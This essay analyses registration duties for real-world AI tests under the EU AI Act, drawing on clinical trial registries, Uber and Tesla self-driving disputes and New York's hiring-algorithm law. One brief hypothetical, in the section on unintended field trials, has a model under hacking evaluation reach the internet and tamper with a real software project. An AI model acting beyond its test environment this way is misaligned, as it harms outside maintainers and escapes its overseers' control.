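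The provider must still register a system it has exempted in this way, but only before placing it on the market or putting it into service, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the provider must document its reasoning by the same point. During a genuine pilot, there may therefore be no entry and no written assessment for an official to request. If Brückner abandons Linde Notes after a bad pilot, neither may ever exist, which would leave the kind of selective record that Simes worried about in medicine.

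The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit the exception somewhat. Under the draft, providers classify their own systems, supervised by market surveillance authorities. A provider cannot rule out high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples and sales material promote them. A system presented as suitable for almost anything may also count as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Hogan Lovells adds that the Commission may assess several AI components together, so Brückner could not safely split Linde into a harmless transcriber and a separate scorer. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exception could be narrower than many providers expect.

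These guidelines will not be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are also less useful for tests than for products, because they rely on instructions, advertising and technical documentation to establish a system's purpose, and a prototype may have very little such material. An official who asked what Linde Notes was for would have to rely mostly on Brückner's answer.

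The Commission originally wanted to go further and abolish registration for self-exempted systems, which its Omnibus proposal presented as a way to reduce the burden on providers whose systems perform only narrow or procedural tasks. The German AI industry association KIBV (2026) welcomed the proposal and said it had argued for the change. Taylor Wessing reports that the EU's data protection bodies opposed it because they thought it would undermine accountability and public trust.

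Parliament and the Council kept the duty to register but shortened the entry. The Omnibus's recitals call registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", yet the law no longer requires providers to summarise briefly why they consider a system not to be high-risk, or to list the countries where it is available. Providers must still name the exception they rely on. An official can therefore see that Brückner calls Linde Notes a narrow procedural task, but has to request the assessment to find out why. Article 49 still refers to the deleted list of countries, which is an editing oversight.

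Registering a few dozen words about an exempted system before its first pilot would take little more work than registering them before its launch, and it would let an authority question the classification while the system was still a prototype.

### Military systems and critical infrastructure

The AI Act does not apply to systems that an organisation uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the organisation is an army or a private contractor. A contractor that tests a camera system with soldiers for a purely military purpose need not register the test, but the exclusion no longer applies if it then tests the same system with police at a railway station. The authority would depend on the contractor or the police to disclose the new use, since it would have no record of the earlier trial.

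Critical infrastructure is a milder case, because developers must still register tests of AI used as a safety component in services such as electricity or water supply, but at national level and not in the EU database. Article 60 specifies neither an EU-wide number nor the Annex IX items for these entries, so countries' lists may differ considerably. There are good security reasons not to keep a complete catalogue of experiments on power grids in one place, but without a shared list, a Polish official can't look up a German test of the same controller.

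McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* considers the exception for low-risk tasks of little practical use to developers of these systems, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than a narrow supporting task. It cites the Commission's example of a fire alarm controller, to which none of the exceptions apply.

### Article 60a: a plan but no register entry

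The largest gap concerns vehicles, aircraft, trains, ships and machinery. Separate EU acts, listed in Section B of Annex I, regulate the safety of these products, and most of the AI Act does not apply to them directly. The Omnibus added an article to let developers test high-risk AI in these products too. The analysis below is an interpretation of that article's text, as there appears to be no court ruling or detailed legal commentary on the missing registration duty.

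Under *Article 60a*, each country may choose whether to allow such tests. If it does, it must adopt a framework of rules and notify the Commission before putting it into effect. The framework must require a testing plan that the developer and the competent authority agree on. It must also apply most of Article 60's conditions, which the new article lists by number:

| Condition in Article 60 | Under Article 60a |
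|---|---|
| (4)(a): submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority | Replaced by a plan agreed with the competent authority |
| (4)(b): approval, possibly through silence | Replaced by the same agreement |
| (4)(c): register the test | Not carried over and not replaced |
| (4)(d) to (j): including a representative in the EU, time limits, consent and qualified oversight | Carried over |
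| (4)(k): it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's outputs | Not carried over |

These rules are stricter than those for hiring tools in that they seem to rule out tacit approval, since an authority cannot easily "agree" to a plan by failing to answer. Dropping the last condition makes sense, because nobody can reverse a car's decision to brake after the car has hit something.

The lack of a registration duty is harder to justify. Lawmakers may have thought it unnecessary because road and aviation authorities already know about tests in their own countries, or left it out because the EU database was designed for Annex III systems. Either way, the Commission will receive each country's framework but not a list of the tests under it. A country can create its own register, and the requirement for "effective governance and accountability arrangements" would give it a reason to,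 but the article doesn't oblige it to do so or to share the entries with its neighbours.

The first version proposed written agreements between interested countries and the Commission, and Taylor Wessing thought that success would depend on whether anyone concluded them. The final version removes that dependence by letting each country act alone, but the Commission now only receives notice of the rules.

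The proposal kept machinery in Section A of Annex I, together with toys and lifts, so a test of an AI safety system in a warehouse robot would have come under Article 60. The final Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, mainly to stop the AI Act and the machinery rules from overlapping. As a side effect, the robot's developer needs an agreed plan, but the AI Act does not require a register entry.

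### Where should a medical device test go?

Medical devices stayed in Section A, so tests of them come under Article 60. The version of that article on artificialintelligenceact.eu generally requires providers to register their tests, with special arrangements only for policing, migration and critical infrastructure. It therefore seems that the maker of an AI system that reads heart scans must register its test.

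It is not clear where real-world tests of AI medical devices would be registered. According to the European Commission, Article 71 sets up the database for high-risk systems "referred to in Article 6(2)", which means Annex III systems, but medical devices become high-risk under Article 6(1). The heading of Annex IX also mentions only Annex III systems. The Omnibus widened Article 60, which covers real-world testing, without changing Article 71 or the heading of Annex IX.

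One solution is to read the database rules broadly and accept the entry anyway. This fits the recital on the extension, which provides for "sufficient safeguards", and is probably what lawmakers meant. On a stricter reading, the database cannot hold the entry, so the provider either cannot meet the condition or does not have to. A court would presumably avoid ruling that the provider cannot meet it, because that would make these tests impossible under a law meant to enable them.

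For heart scans, the practical loss may be small. Article 60 leaves other laws on product testing untouched, and EU medical device law has its own application procedure for clinical investigations, so a health authority may well know about the trial already. Officials have no equally obvious other way to learn about a trial of an AI safety component in a toy or a lift. A product on both lists, such as a medical device that recognises emotions, avoids the problem because the database covers it as an Annex III system. For other products, the simplest fix would be to add a reference to Article 6(1) in Article 71 and change the heading of Annex IX.

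### Uber and Tesla: what a human driver changes

Uber's 2016 trial in San Francisco shows how much can depend on the definition of a test. On 14 December, the company began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos, with staff in the front seats, without a testing permit. California law defined autonomous technology as able to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Uber argued that its cars needed constant monitoring, so they weren't autonomous and didn't need a permit. The California DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars a week later. Uber trucked them to Arizona, which required no special permit and whose governor had publicly invited the company.

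On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The board attributed the crash primarily to the safety driver, who was looking at her phone. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its drivers had also contributed, as had Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing and submit a plan for managing risks such as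 inattentive drivers.

A California permit would not necessarily have saved her. The state's rules at the time required trained drivers, insurance and reports, but officials did not examine how the software handled pedestrians. Uber also got a California permit in March 2017 but kept testing in Arizona. The ease of moving between states is more relevant to Europe. A developer that disliked one state's rules needed only a few days to move its cars to another, and European developers may have a similar choice because Article 60a leaves each EU country to write its own framework.

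Tesla made much the same argument as Uber and had more success. It classes Autopilot and Full Self-Driving as driver assistance because a human must supervise them constantly. California's testing rules apply only to systems with a higher level of automation, so Tesla could give customers a product called "Full Self-Driving Beta" without treating them as test drivers or filing disengagement reports on their trips. In early 2023, Tesla recalled the software over its behaviour at intersections, which affected about 363,000 vehicles. The DMV told Tesla in 2022 that it was reconsidering the classification, but then acted mainly on the marketing. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's advertising was misleading, and in February 2026 it dropped a threatened suspension after Tesla changed the wording.

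In early 2026 Tesla still sold its customer system as driver assistance, under the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and had no California permit for driverless tests. In Texas, where it started a robotaxi service in 2025, it reports the robotaxis' crashes to NHTSA as crashes of an automated driving system.

Tesla's position has some merit. A driver who must be ready to take over is legally responsible for the car, and if every new driver assistance feature needed a testing permit, California would have to license a large part of the car industry. But exempting systems under human supervision rests on the assumption that people will supervise them properly, and the crash in Tempe happened because a paid safety driver didn't. The exception in Article 6(3) for systems that only prepare a human's decision rests on a similar assumption.

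NHTSA's Standing General Order largely avoids the argument over whether a car is "autonomous", because reporting depends on whether a system was on shortly before a crash, which is much easier to establish. The order covers a narrower set of crashes for driver assistance, but Tesla cannot avoid reporting a fatal crash by labelling its system driver assistance instead of autonomous.

### A test that was not meant to be a field trial

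Some tests could affect systems outside the test by accident. Suppose a laboratory in Paris is evaluating how well a general-purpose model can hack, and intends it to attack only a simulated network. The model has internet access through an oversight, and it tampers with a real software project. The project's maintainer notices before any harm is done.

The laboratory would probably not have had to register its test. Testing a general-purpose model's hacking abilities is not a use on the Annex III list, and the laboratory did not set out to run a field trial. A duty to register a test before it starts depends on what the tester expects to happen, so an authority needs incident reports to learn about events like this one. Even those might not be enough, because the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that involves actual harm or a breach of fundamental rights law, and a near miss involves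 neither.

### How wide should the trigger be?

A duty to register every experiment with AI would be much worse than the current rule, even though it is easy to find odd cases just outside the rule's boundary. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reported that several large technology companies each ran more than 10,000 online experiments a year. At five minutes per entry, an official would need more than 800 hours to read one such company's list. Most entries would concern things like page layout, and the official would probably miss the few that mattered.

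But most of those extra entries come from dropping the link to high-risk uses, which is unnecessary. A better rule would keep the Annex III list and require registration whenever a system's output could affect a real person in one of those settings. It would cover Linde Notes, whose transcripts reach a recruiter, but not a silent run. Neither the developer's own view of the risk nor the word "beta" would affect whether a test had to be registered. The drawback would be more entries from small companies with fairly harmless tools, so the form would have to stay short.

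Experiments on products already on the market are the hardest to fit into a duty to register. Requiring an entry before each one would again flood the register, though on a smaller scale, and would give companies a reason to describe experiments as routine updates. A periodic summary seems more sensible, just as NHTSA lets companies put less serious crashes in a monthly report. Brückner might report twice a year how many applicants it had randomly assigned to different scoring rules and whether any group did worse.

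The fixes to Article 60a and Article 71 do not require such a compromise. Developers must already write a plan for the tests concerned and obtain an authority's agreement or approval, so a five-item entry would add very little work.

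## Tests that should be registered and are not

A register can also miss tests that the law covers, because developers don't file entries for them. An official who finds 60 entries for hiring tools can't tell from the register whether companies ran 60 such tests or 600. Measuring the gap requires a second list of tests, drawn from a different source, to compare with the register. Medical researchers have made such comparisons for years, and their results give the best available idea of how many trials go unregistered and what makes people register them.

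### How many medical trials go missing

The journal editors' rule of 2005 quickly increased registration. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted 13,153 entries in the American register on 20 May and 22,714 on 11 October, a rise of 73%. Part of the rise was a backlog, since the rule also covered trials already running, which investigators had until mid-September to register. Many of the new entries gave little information. ICMJE (2005), the committee behind the rule, had warned that its members would treat an entry with missing or uninformative fields as inadequate, but companies still left the main outcome blank in 24% of the studies they registered between those two dates in May and October.

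A jump in entries does not show what share of trials were registered, because nobody knew how many trials there were. Later studies instead checked how many published trials were registered. *Registration of published randomized trials*, which pooled 19 such studies, estimated that the registered share of published randomised trials rose from 25% in 2005, when the rule took effect, to 52% in 2015.

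Many of the existing entries came too late to prevent selective reporting. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* (Pscheidl, Weber and colleagues, 2025) examined 188 trials of drugs against COVID-19 and could confirm that 58% had registered before enrolling anyone. Another 27% had registered late or never, and the dates for the other 15% were missing or contradictory. Practice seems to be improving. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 52% of trials that reached their main completion date in 2014 had registered early, compared with 71% in 2017.

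Comparing the register with published trials can miss unregistered ones, because researchers who leave a trial off the register may not publish it either. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues, 2025) instead used the files of ethics committees in Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada. Of 347 randomised trials that these committees approved in 2016, 84.7% were registered before the first patient enrolled, 9.5% were registered late and 5.8% (20 trials) were apparently never registered. A few of those 20 may never have started. Companies failed to register 2.8% of their trials and other sponsors 9.0%, and the overall rate of non-registration had barely changed since 2012.

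Of the 20 unregistered trials, 18 had no journal article either, so a search of the journals would have found only two.

Britain's Health Research Authority now makes a similar comparison every year. According to its *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* (2026), ethics committees approved 1,346 clinical trials in 2024, and 94% of these were reported to the authority as registered or being registered. Since 2022 the authority has automatically registered trials that go through its combined approval procedure, unless the sponsor asks to use the American register.

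A market surveillance authority could likewise create the register entry for an AI test itself when it approves the testing plan. This would help companies that misunderstand the rules. Some medical researchers fail to register because they assume that ethics approval is enough, and Brückner, the invented maker of the interview agent Linde, could similarly assume that submitting its plan was enough. But a company that doesn't tell the authority about its test would still have no entry.

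### What journals could withhold

Registration rates depend heavily on who is checking. *Reporting of Trial Registration Numbers in Publications of Vaccine Randomized Clinical Trials* found a registration number in 98.1% of articles in journals that belong to the editors' committee, but in only 85.4% of articles in journals with no link to it. Pscheidl and colleagues found a much wider gap for COVID-19 trials. In journals that followed the committee's rule, 69% had been registered in advance, compared with 26% elsewhere.

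A comparison within one country supports the same conclusion. *Clinical trial registration and CONSORT adherence in obstetrics and gynecology journals* found that Chinese researchers had registered 84 of the 97 trials they published in English-language journals but only 2 of the 15 they published in Chinese-language ones. Fifteen trials is a small sample, and none of these comparisons can separate the effect of the rule from the quality of the team, because well-organised teams probably both register more often and submit to stricter journals. The jump in 2005 is better evidence that the rule itself had an effect, because the quality of research teams cannot have changed much in five months.

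The rule had force because researchers wanted publication and editors could refuse it. An editor needs only a minute or two to look up a registration number and compare two dates. Researchers could not fix a missed registration later, because the register records when each entry arrived.

Rejected authors can get around the editors' rule by going to another journal. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials submitted to that journal between 2019 and 2021 that had not been properly registered in advance. Of these, 155 were eventually published, 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow the rule. Only 24 of the published articles disclosed the problem. Among the trials registered late, the median delay was 193 days after the first patient enrolled.

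AI has no gatekeeper quite like this, but there are three plausible candidates.

Making market access depend on registration would give providers the strongest incentive to register. The AI Act could require a provider to list the registration number of every real-world test behind its product, and to leave out results from tests it did not register in time. It is not yet clear who would check that providers comply. Providers of most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, assess their own compliance, so no outsider reviews their documentation before the product goes on sale. The requirement would be easier to enforce for medical devices, because an independent body examines many of them before sale.

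Public procurement could work sooner, since a buyer can set conditions without waiting for a new law. If Brückner tells a public hospital that Linde raised job offers by 12% in a pilot, the hospital can ask for the pilot's registration number. A few large buyers who always asked would have some of the influence that the leading journals had in 2005. But a hospital that badly needs nurses may not care how a vendor documented its pilot, and a vendor facing a strict buyer can sell to another one instead, just as authors took their papers to other journals.

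Insurers have the most direct interest because they pay if a test harms someone. They could make registration a condition of cover, but the AI Act does not require insurance for a test, so a company could run one uninsured.

All three give companies a reason to register tests that later fail, even though a company that abandons a product never asks anyone to buy, approve or insure the finished version. When a pilot starts, Brückner doesn't know whether the results will be good. If it can use good results only from pilots it registered in advance, it has to register every pilot that might succeed, including the ones that later fail. The journals' rule was effective because of the same uncertainty. This incentive would not influence a company that never intended to show its results to anyone.

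### When employers decide whether the law applies

New York City's law on hiring algorithms shows what happens without such a gatekeeper. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers tools in regular use as well as tests. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool. There is no central register, so anyone checking compliance has to search employers' websites one at a time.

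For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They looked for audit reports and notices as an ordinary applicant might, and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers with open jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

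Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool. It may have sent its notice by email, put the audit where nobody could find it, or still be looking for an auditor. Most importantly, it may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. An employer that gave Linde's scores the same weight as a language test would probably have no duties under these rules.

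The researchers call this situation "null compliance". An outsider who finds no evidence of compliance cannot conclude that the employer broke the law, because only the employer knows whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audit reports that the students had missed.

The audits that employers did post looked suspiciously good. Regulators commonly compare the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups, and a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. But auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market would fail the same test, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. A poor result could help an applicant sue the employer, so withholding an audit may cost the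 employer less than complying. This resembles the selective publication that led doctors to want trial registers.

The city did not do much better than the students, although it had official powers. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints to find offenders, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that few employers were breaking the law. The department has agreed to most of the recommended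 changes.

New York City's list of its own AI tools has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to declare which AI systems they use. A city spokesperson said the latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but we can't tell from the total whether that reflects better reporting or more use of AI.

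The British government has taken a more organised approach. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a common form for describing the algorithmic tools they use, and the government publishes the completed forms in a single register. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, says the standard appeared in November 2021 and became mandatory in 2025 for central government departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers). The register held 125 records in April 2026. Tesseract's undated *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* counts 136 records from 73 public bodies.

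By the end of 2025, the government had published a record for every relevant tool that its departments had identified by that March. The departments identified the tools themselves, so outsiders cannot tell how many they missed. The total also includes very different kinds of tools. The government's page, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, lists a mortgage repayment calculator alongside a system that assesses applications for advance welfare payments for fraud. One record describes a tool for checking job advertisements that its owner is still only "proposing". This shows that a register of tools can reveal a project before it starts, which is the only time that disclosing a temporary trial is useful.

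### Trials that came to light in other ways

Some field trials of AI became public without any register, and they give an idea of what else might be missing.

Network Rail, which owns Britain's railway infrastructure, tested AI cameras at eight stations over about two years. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, obtained documents about the trials through a freedom of information request, and the magazine WIRED reported on them in June 2024. Most of the cameras were used to detect problems such as trespassing, overcrowding and bicycle theft. But according to the documents, cameras near ticket barriers also sent images of passengers to Amazon's image analysis software, which estimated their age, gender and emotions.

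A rule like the EU's would have covered only part of this trial. The Annex III list includes emotion recognition and systems that use people's bodies or faces to sort them by protected characteristics, but not the detection of crowds or stolen bicycles. The covered part would have required passengers' consent, because Article 60 lets only law enforcement bodies test without it, and passengers at the ticket barrier had not consented. A European operator that registered the same trial would have been disclosing a plan to break the law, so operators with the worst tests may have the strongest reason not to register them.

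In May 2025 the *Washington Post* revealed that New Orleans police had used live facial recognition for two years, receiving automatic alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. A 2022 city ordinance allowed facial recognition only in searches for specific suspects in violent crimes and required the police to report its use to the city council. According to the newspaper, those reports omitted the arrests that resulted from the alerts. The police chief had paused the alerts in April.

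Article 60 would not have required New Orleans to register its system as a test, because the police were using it for everyday work with no end date. Other parts of the AI Act would have applied. The Act bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, and requires prior authorisation and, normally, registration for the exceptions. But the New Orleans police did not follow the disclosure rule they already had, so they might not have followed a registration rule either.

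In the third case, the researchers disclosed the trial themselves. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team used AI to post more than 1,000 comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as real people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The team told the forum's moderators after the experiment ended, and the moderators told users in April. According to the researchers' draft paper, no user had voiced suspicion that AI was writing the comments.

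The EU rule would almost certainly not have covered this trial even if the university had been in the EU (Switzerland is not a member). Annex III lists systems meant to influence how people vote, but not persuasive systems in general, and the team could probably have relied on the exemption for scientific research. The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand, but the participants did not know about it.

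Of these three cases, a register under Article 60 would have listed only some of the cameras at British stations. Three famous cases are not a random sample, so this is weak evidence about registers in general. They also came to light in ways that a trial by a company like Brückner mostly could not. Freedom of information laws apply to public bodies, and a newspaper will spend months investigating a police force but probably not a pilot at two care homes in Saxony.

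### Estimating the number of missing tests

Two incomplete lists can be enough to estimate a total. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later see how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. For AI tests, the register is the first catch. If it lists n1 tests, an independent source finds n2, and m tests appear on both lists, then

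total ≈ n1 × n2 / m

In an invented example, the register lists 60 tests of hiring tools in Germany in 2027. A trade union surveys works councils, the elected staff bodies in German companies, and learns of 40 tests, of which 24, or 60%, are in the register. If the union's list is a fair sample, the register also contains about 60% of all tests, so the total is about 60 / 0.6 = 100. The union found 16 of the roughly 40 tests missing from the register, and the other 24 are on neither list. With lists this short, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from roughly 80 to 120.

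The estimate depends on the two sources being independent, which means that a test's presence in the register must not make the union more or less likely to find it. Secrecy breaks this assumption. A company that hides a test from the authority will probably hide it from its staff too, so the same tests go missing from both lists. In the following invented example, companies actually ran 150 tests, 80 of them openly and 70 in secret:

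| | Open tests | Secret tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually run | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| In the register | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| Found by the union | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| On both lists | 24 | 0 | 24 |

An analyst sees only the last three figures in the right-hand column, which are the same as before, so the formula again gives 100, although the true total is 150. This estimate is close to the number of open tests but leaves out most of the secret ones.

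The same error occurs with real trials. Of the 347 trials that Speich and colleagues studied, 327 were in a register, 249 had a journal article and 247 had both. Somebody using only the registers and journals would have estimated a total of 327 × 249 / 247, or about 330 trials, with about three of them unregistered. The ethics committees' files showed that 20 were unregistered.

The estimate can also be too high. Journalists look for tests that somebody is hiding, so few of the tests they find will be in the register, and a small overlap inflates the estimated total. An analyst should therefore treat an estimate based on a union's list as roughly a minimum and be very careful with one based on journalists' reports.

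Article 60 entries are closed to the public by default, so the union could not check its own list against the register and would have to give the list to an authority. Someone would then have to recognise that "Linde, version 2.3" in the register and "the phone interview pilot" in a works council's minutes are the same test. Both lists must also cover the same kind of test. If the union counts silent runs, which probably don't need an entry, the register will look less complete than it is.

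Random inspections are the best way to find tests that companies keep secret. The authority could pick 200 employers at random and send inspectors to ask each one about AI tests in the past year. The share of those tests that were registered would be a fair estimate of the register's coverage, because companies could not influence whether they were picked. Wright and colleagues also picked employers at random, but the students could see only public websites, while inspectors could read contracts and talk to recruiters. Inspectors would still miss a test that everyone in the company denied, though it is harder to get everyone to deny a test than to leave it unregistered.

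### What an incomplete register can prove

A mandatory register can help regulators even if many companies ignore it, because it makes a secret test an offence in itself. Otherwise, an authority that hears about such a test has to show that it harmed someone or broke some other rule, which may take years, particularly if the developer has deleted the data. Under a duty to register, the authority only has to show that the test took place, that the law covered it and that it was not registered before it started. A rejected applicant's recording of a call with Linde could be enough to start an investigation, and an official could check the register the same day.

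In medicine, dated register entries can be useful evidence. *The BMJ* asked authors whether they had registered their trial in advance. Of 72 who answered and had registered late, 60 said yes. Blanco and colleagues showed that they were wrong by comparing the registration date with the date the first patient enrolled. They took the enrolment date from the manuscripts because other researchers had found that authors sometimes change the start date in the register to make a late entry look on time. An AI register should therefore keep every earlier version of an entry.

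But the argument works only if the authority can show that the law covered the test, and New York's law failed on this point. The AI Act is clearer for a tool like Linde, because hiring is on the Annex III list however much weight the recruiter gives the score. It is much less clear for a tool whose provider has decided that it performs only a narrow procedural task. Proof of a missing entry also has little effect if nobody acts on it, as what later happened to the trials submitted to *The BMJ* suggests.

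A short annual statement would make it easier to tell whether a company with no registered tests had actually run none. Every provider that sells or develops systems for an Annex III use could either list the registration numbers of its real-world tests or declare that it ran none. Until 2025, NHTSA required similar statements from companies that had no crashes to report. The statement would take an honest company a few minutes. A company that had run a secret pilot would have to put a false answer in writing, and could no longer say that it had forgotten the form or had never heard of the rule. The authority would still need a list of the companies that should file, but this is much easier to compile than a list of tests.

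## What a summary entry leaves out

A company that registers its test on time may still disclose very little. Suppose Brückner has filed the entry for Linde shown earlier, which is more detailed than Annex IX requires. In June 2027, halfway through the test, a nurse complains that the voice agent kept interrupting her, and a German official opens the entry to find out more. The table shows where the official could find answers to five obvious questions, assuming Brückner wrote a good testing plan and keeps careful records of each call.

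| Question | Register entry | Testing plan | Brückner's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version of the model is running? | "Linde, version 2.3", with the language model unnamed | The language model in use at the start | The model used for each call, if its supplier discloses changes |
| Which groups does the test expose? | About 1,800 applicants at eleven sites | Expected numbers by age, sex and first language | Actual numbers by age, sex and first language |
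| How often does Linde make mistakes? | No answer | Error rates from laboratory tests | Failed calls, and any transcript errors that somebody has checked |
| What would stop the test? | No answer | The maximum rate of failed calls | The current rate of failed calls |
| How often do recruiters overrule Linde? | No answer | Who may overrule it, and how | How often a recruiter's decision departed from the score |

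For this complaint, the version probably matters most. Linde's manner of speaking depends largely on a language model that Brückner licenses. If the supplier replaced that model in May, Linde might have started interrupting people even though Brückner had changed nothing, and the label "Linde, version 2.3" would still be correct. The rules for finished products leave the same gap. In *AICat*, Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2025) found that providers registering a system before selling it need not submit information about the AI models inside it. An official who traced the interruptions to a faulty model therefore couldn't search the database for other hiring tools that use it.

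Some information is missing because nobody has it. Brückner probably doesn't ask applicants about disabilities, since data protection law restricts the collection of health data, so nobody can say whether Linde interrupts people with a speech impairment more often than others. Scoring mistakes are even harder to count. A low score is a mistake if the nurse would have been good at the job, but the hospital never finds that out about a nurse it turned down. Random assignment lets Brückner compare the two groups' job offer rates and average later performance, but it doesn't identify the people Linde scored wrongly.

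The logs may also be missing the worst cases, because applicants who withdraw can have their data deleted, and those whose interview went badly seem more likely to withdraw.

The register also holds no results, so readers can't compare what a company planned to measure with what it found. Medical researchers can make that comparison, and they have learned a lot from it about how entries fail.

### Comparing entries with published results

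A company that measures enough things can usually find one that looks good. Suppose Linde makes no difference to anything, and Brückner compares its two groups of applicants on 20 unrelated measures. If each measure has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. Brückner could then present that measure as its main one from the start. Medical researchers call this outcome switching, and they can detect it by comparing the published trial with an entry made before anyone knew the results.

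*Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) covers 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. Only 147 had an adequate registry entry, meaning one filed before the trial ended and with a clear main outcome. Another 39 had an entry whose main outcome was missing or unclear. Of the 147 adequately registered trials, 46 (31%) published a different main outcome from the registered one. The researchers could determine what the change favoured in 23 of those 46, and in 19 of the 23 it favoured a statistically significant result.

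Published main outcomes still often differ from the registered ones. Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, found 27 studies that had compared the two. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the main outcome. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a more recent study of trials in gastroenterology and liver disease, found major discrepancies in 27% of them.

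In *COMPare*, a team at Oxford (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tried to correct such articles as they appeared. The team checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the trial's protocol (its full plan), or with the register entry if they could find no protocol from before the trial, and accepted any change that the article disclosed. Even so, 58 trials (87%) had undisclosed discrepancies. Authors had left out almost half of the secondary outcomes they had planned to report, and had added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without disclosing that they were new. Many of the discrepancies concerned minor measures, so they don't show that all 58 trials were misleading, but 13 trials left out a main outcome entirely.

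The team wrote a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. *The Lancet* published 80% of the letters it received, after an average of 150 days. The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the register and the protocol. That comparison had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* considered inaccurate entries more an issue for the people who oversee the registers. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that register entries were often "vague or erroneous", and that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor ones.

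The second objection doesn't apply, because the team accepted changes that authors disclosed. The complaint about vagueness has more merit. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues themselves found three different sets of outcomes in two registers and a protocol from the same period. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 55 of 413 trials had registered a main outcome too vaguely to compare with the published one. Nobody can tell whether those researchers switched outcomes, because almost any result would fit what they registered.

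### Did declaring outcomes change the results?

If researchers used to pick their main outcome after seeing the data, success rates should fall once they have to declare it first. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found such a fall in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, which covered 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All 25 later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

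Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after the trial, they might have reported about as many successes as researchers did before 2000.

But a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of registration, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Registration and publication date coincide exactly in their sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. For instance, routine heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Their data do make some other explanations less likely. Tougher comparisons probably weren't the reason, because the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed.

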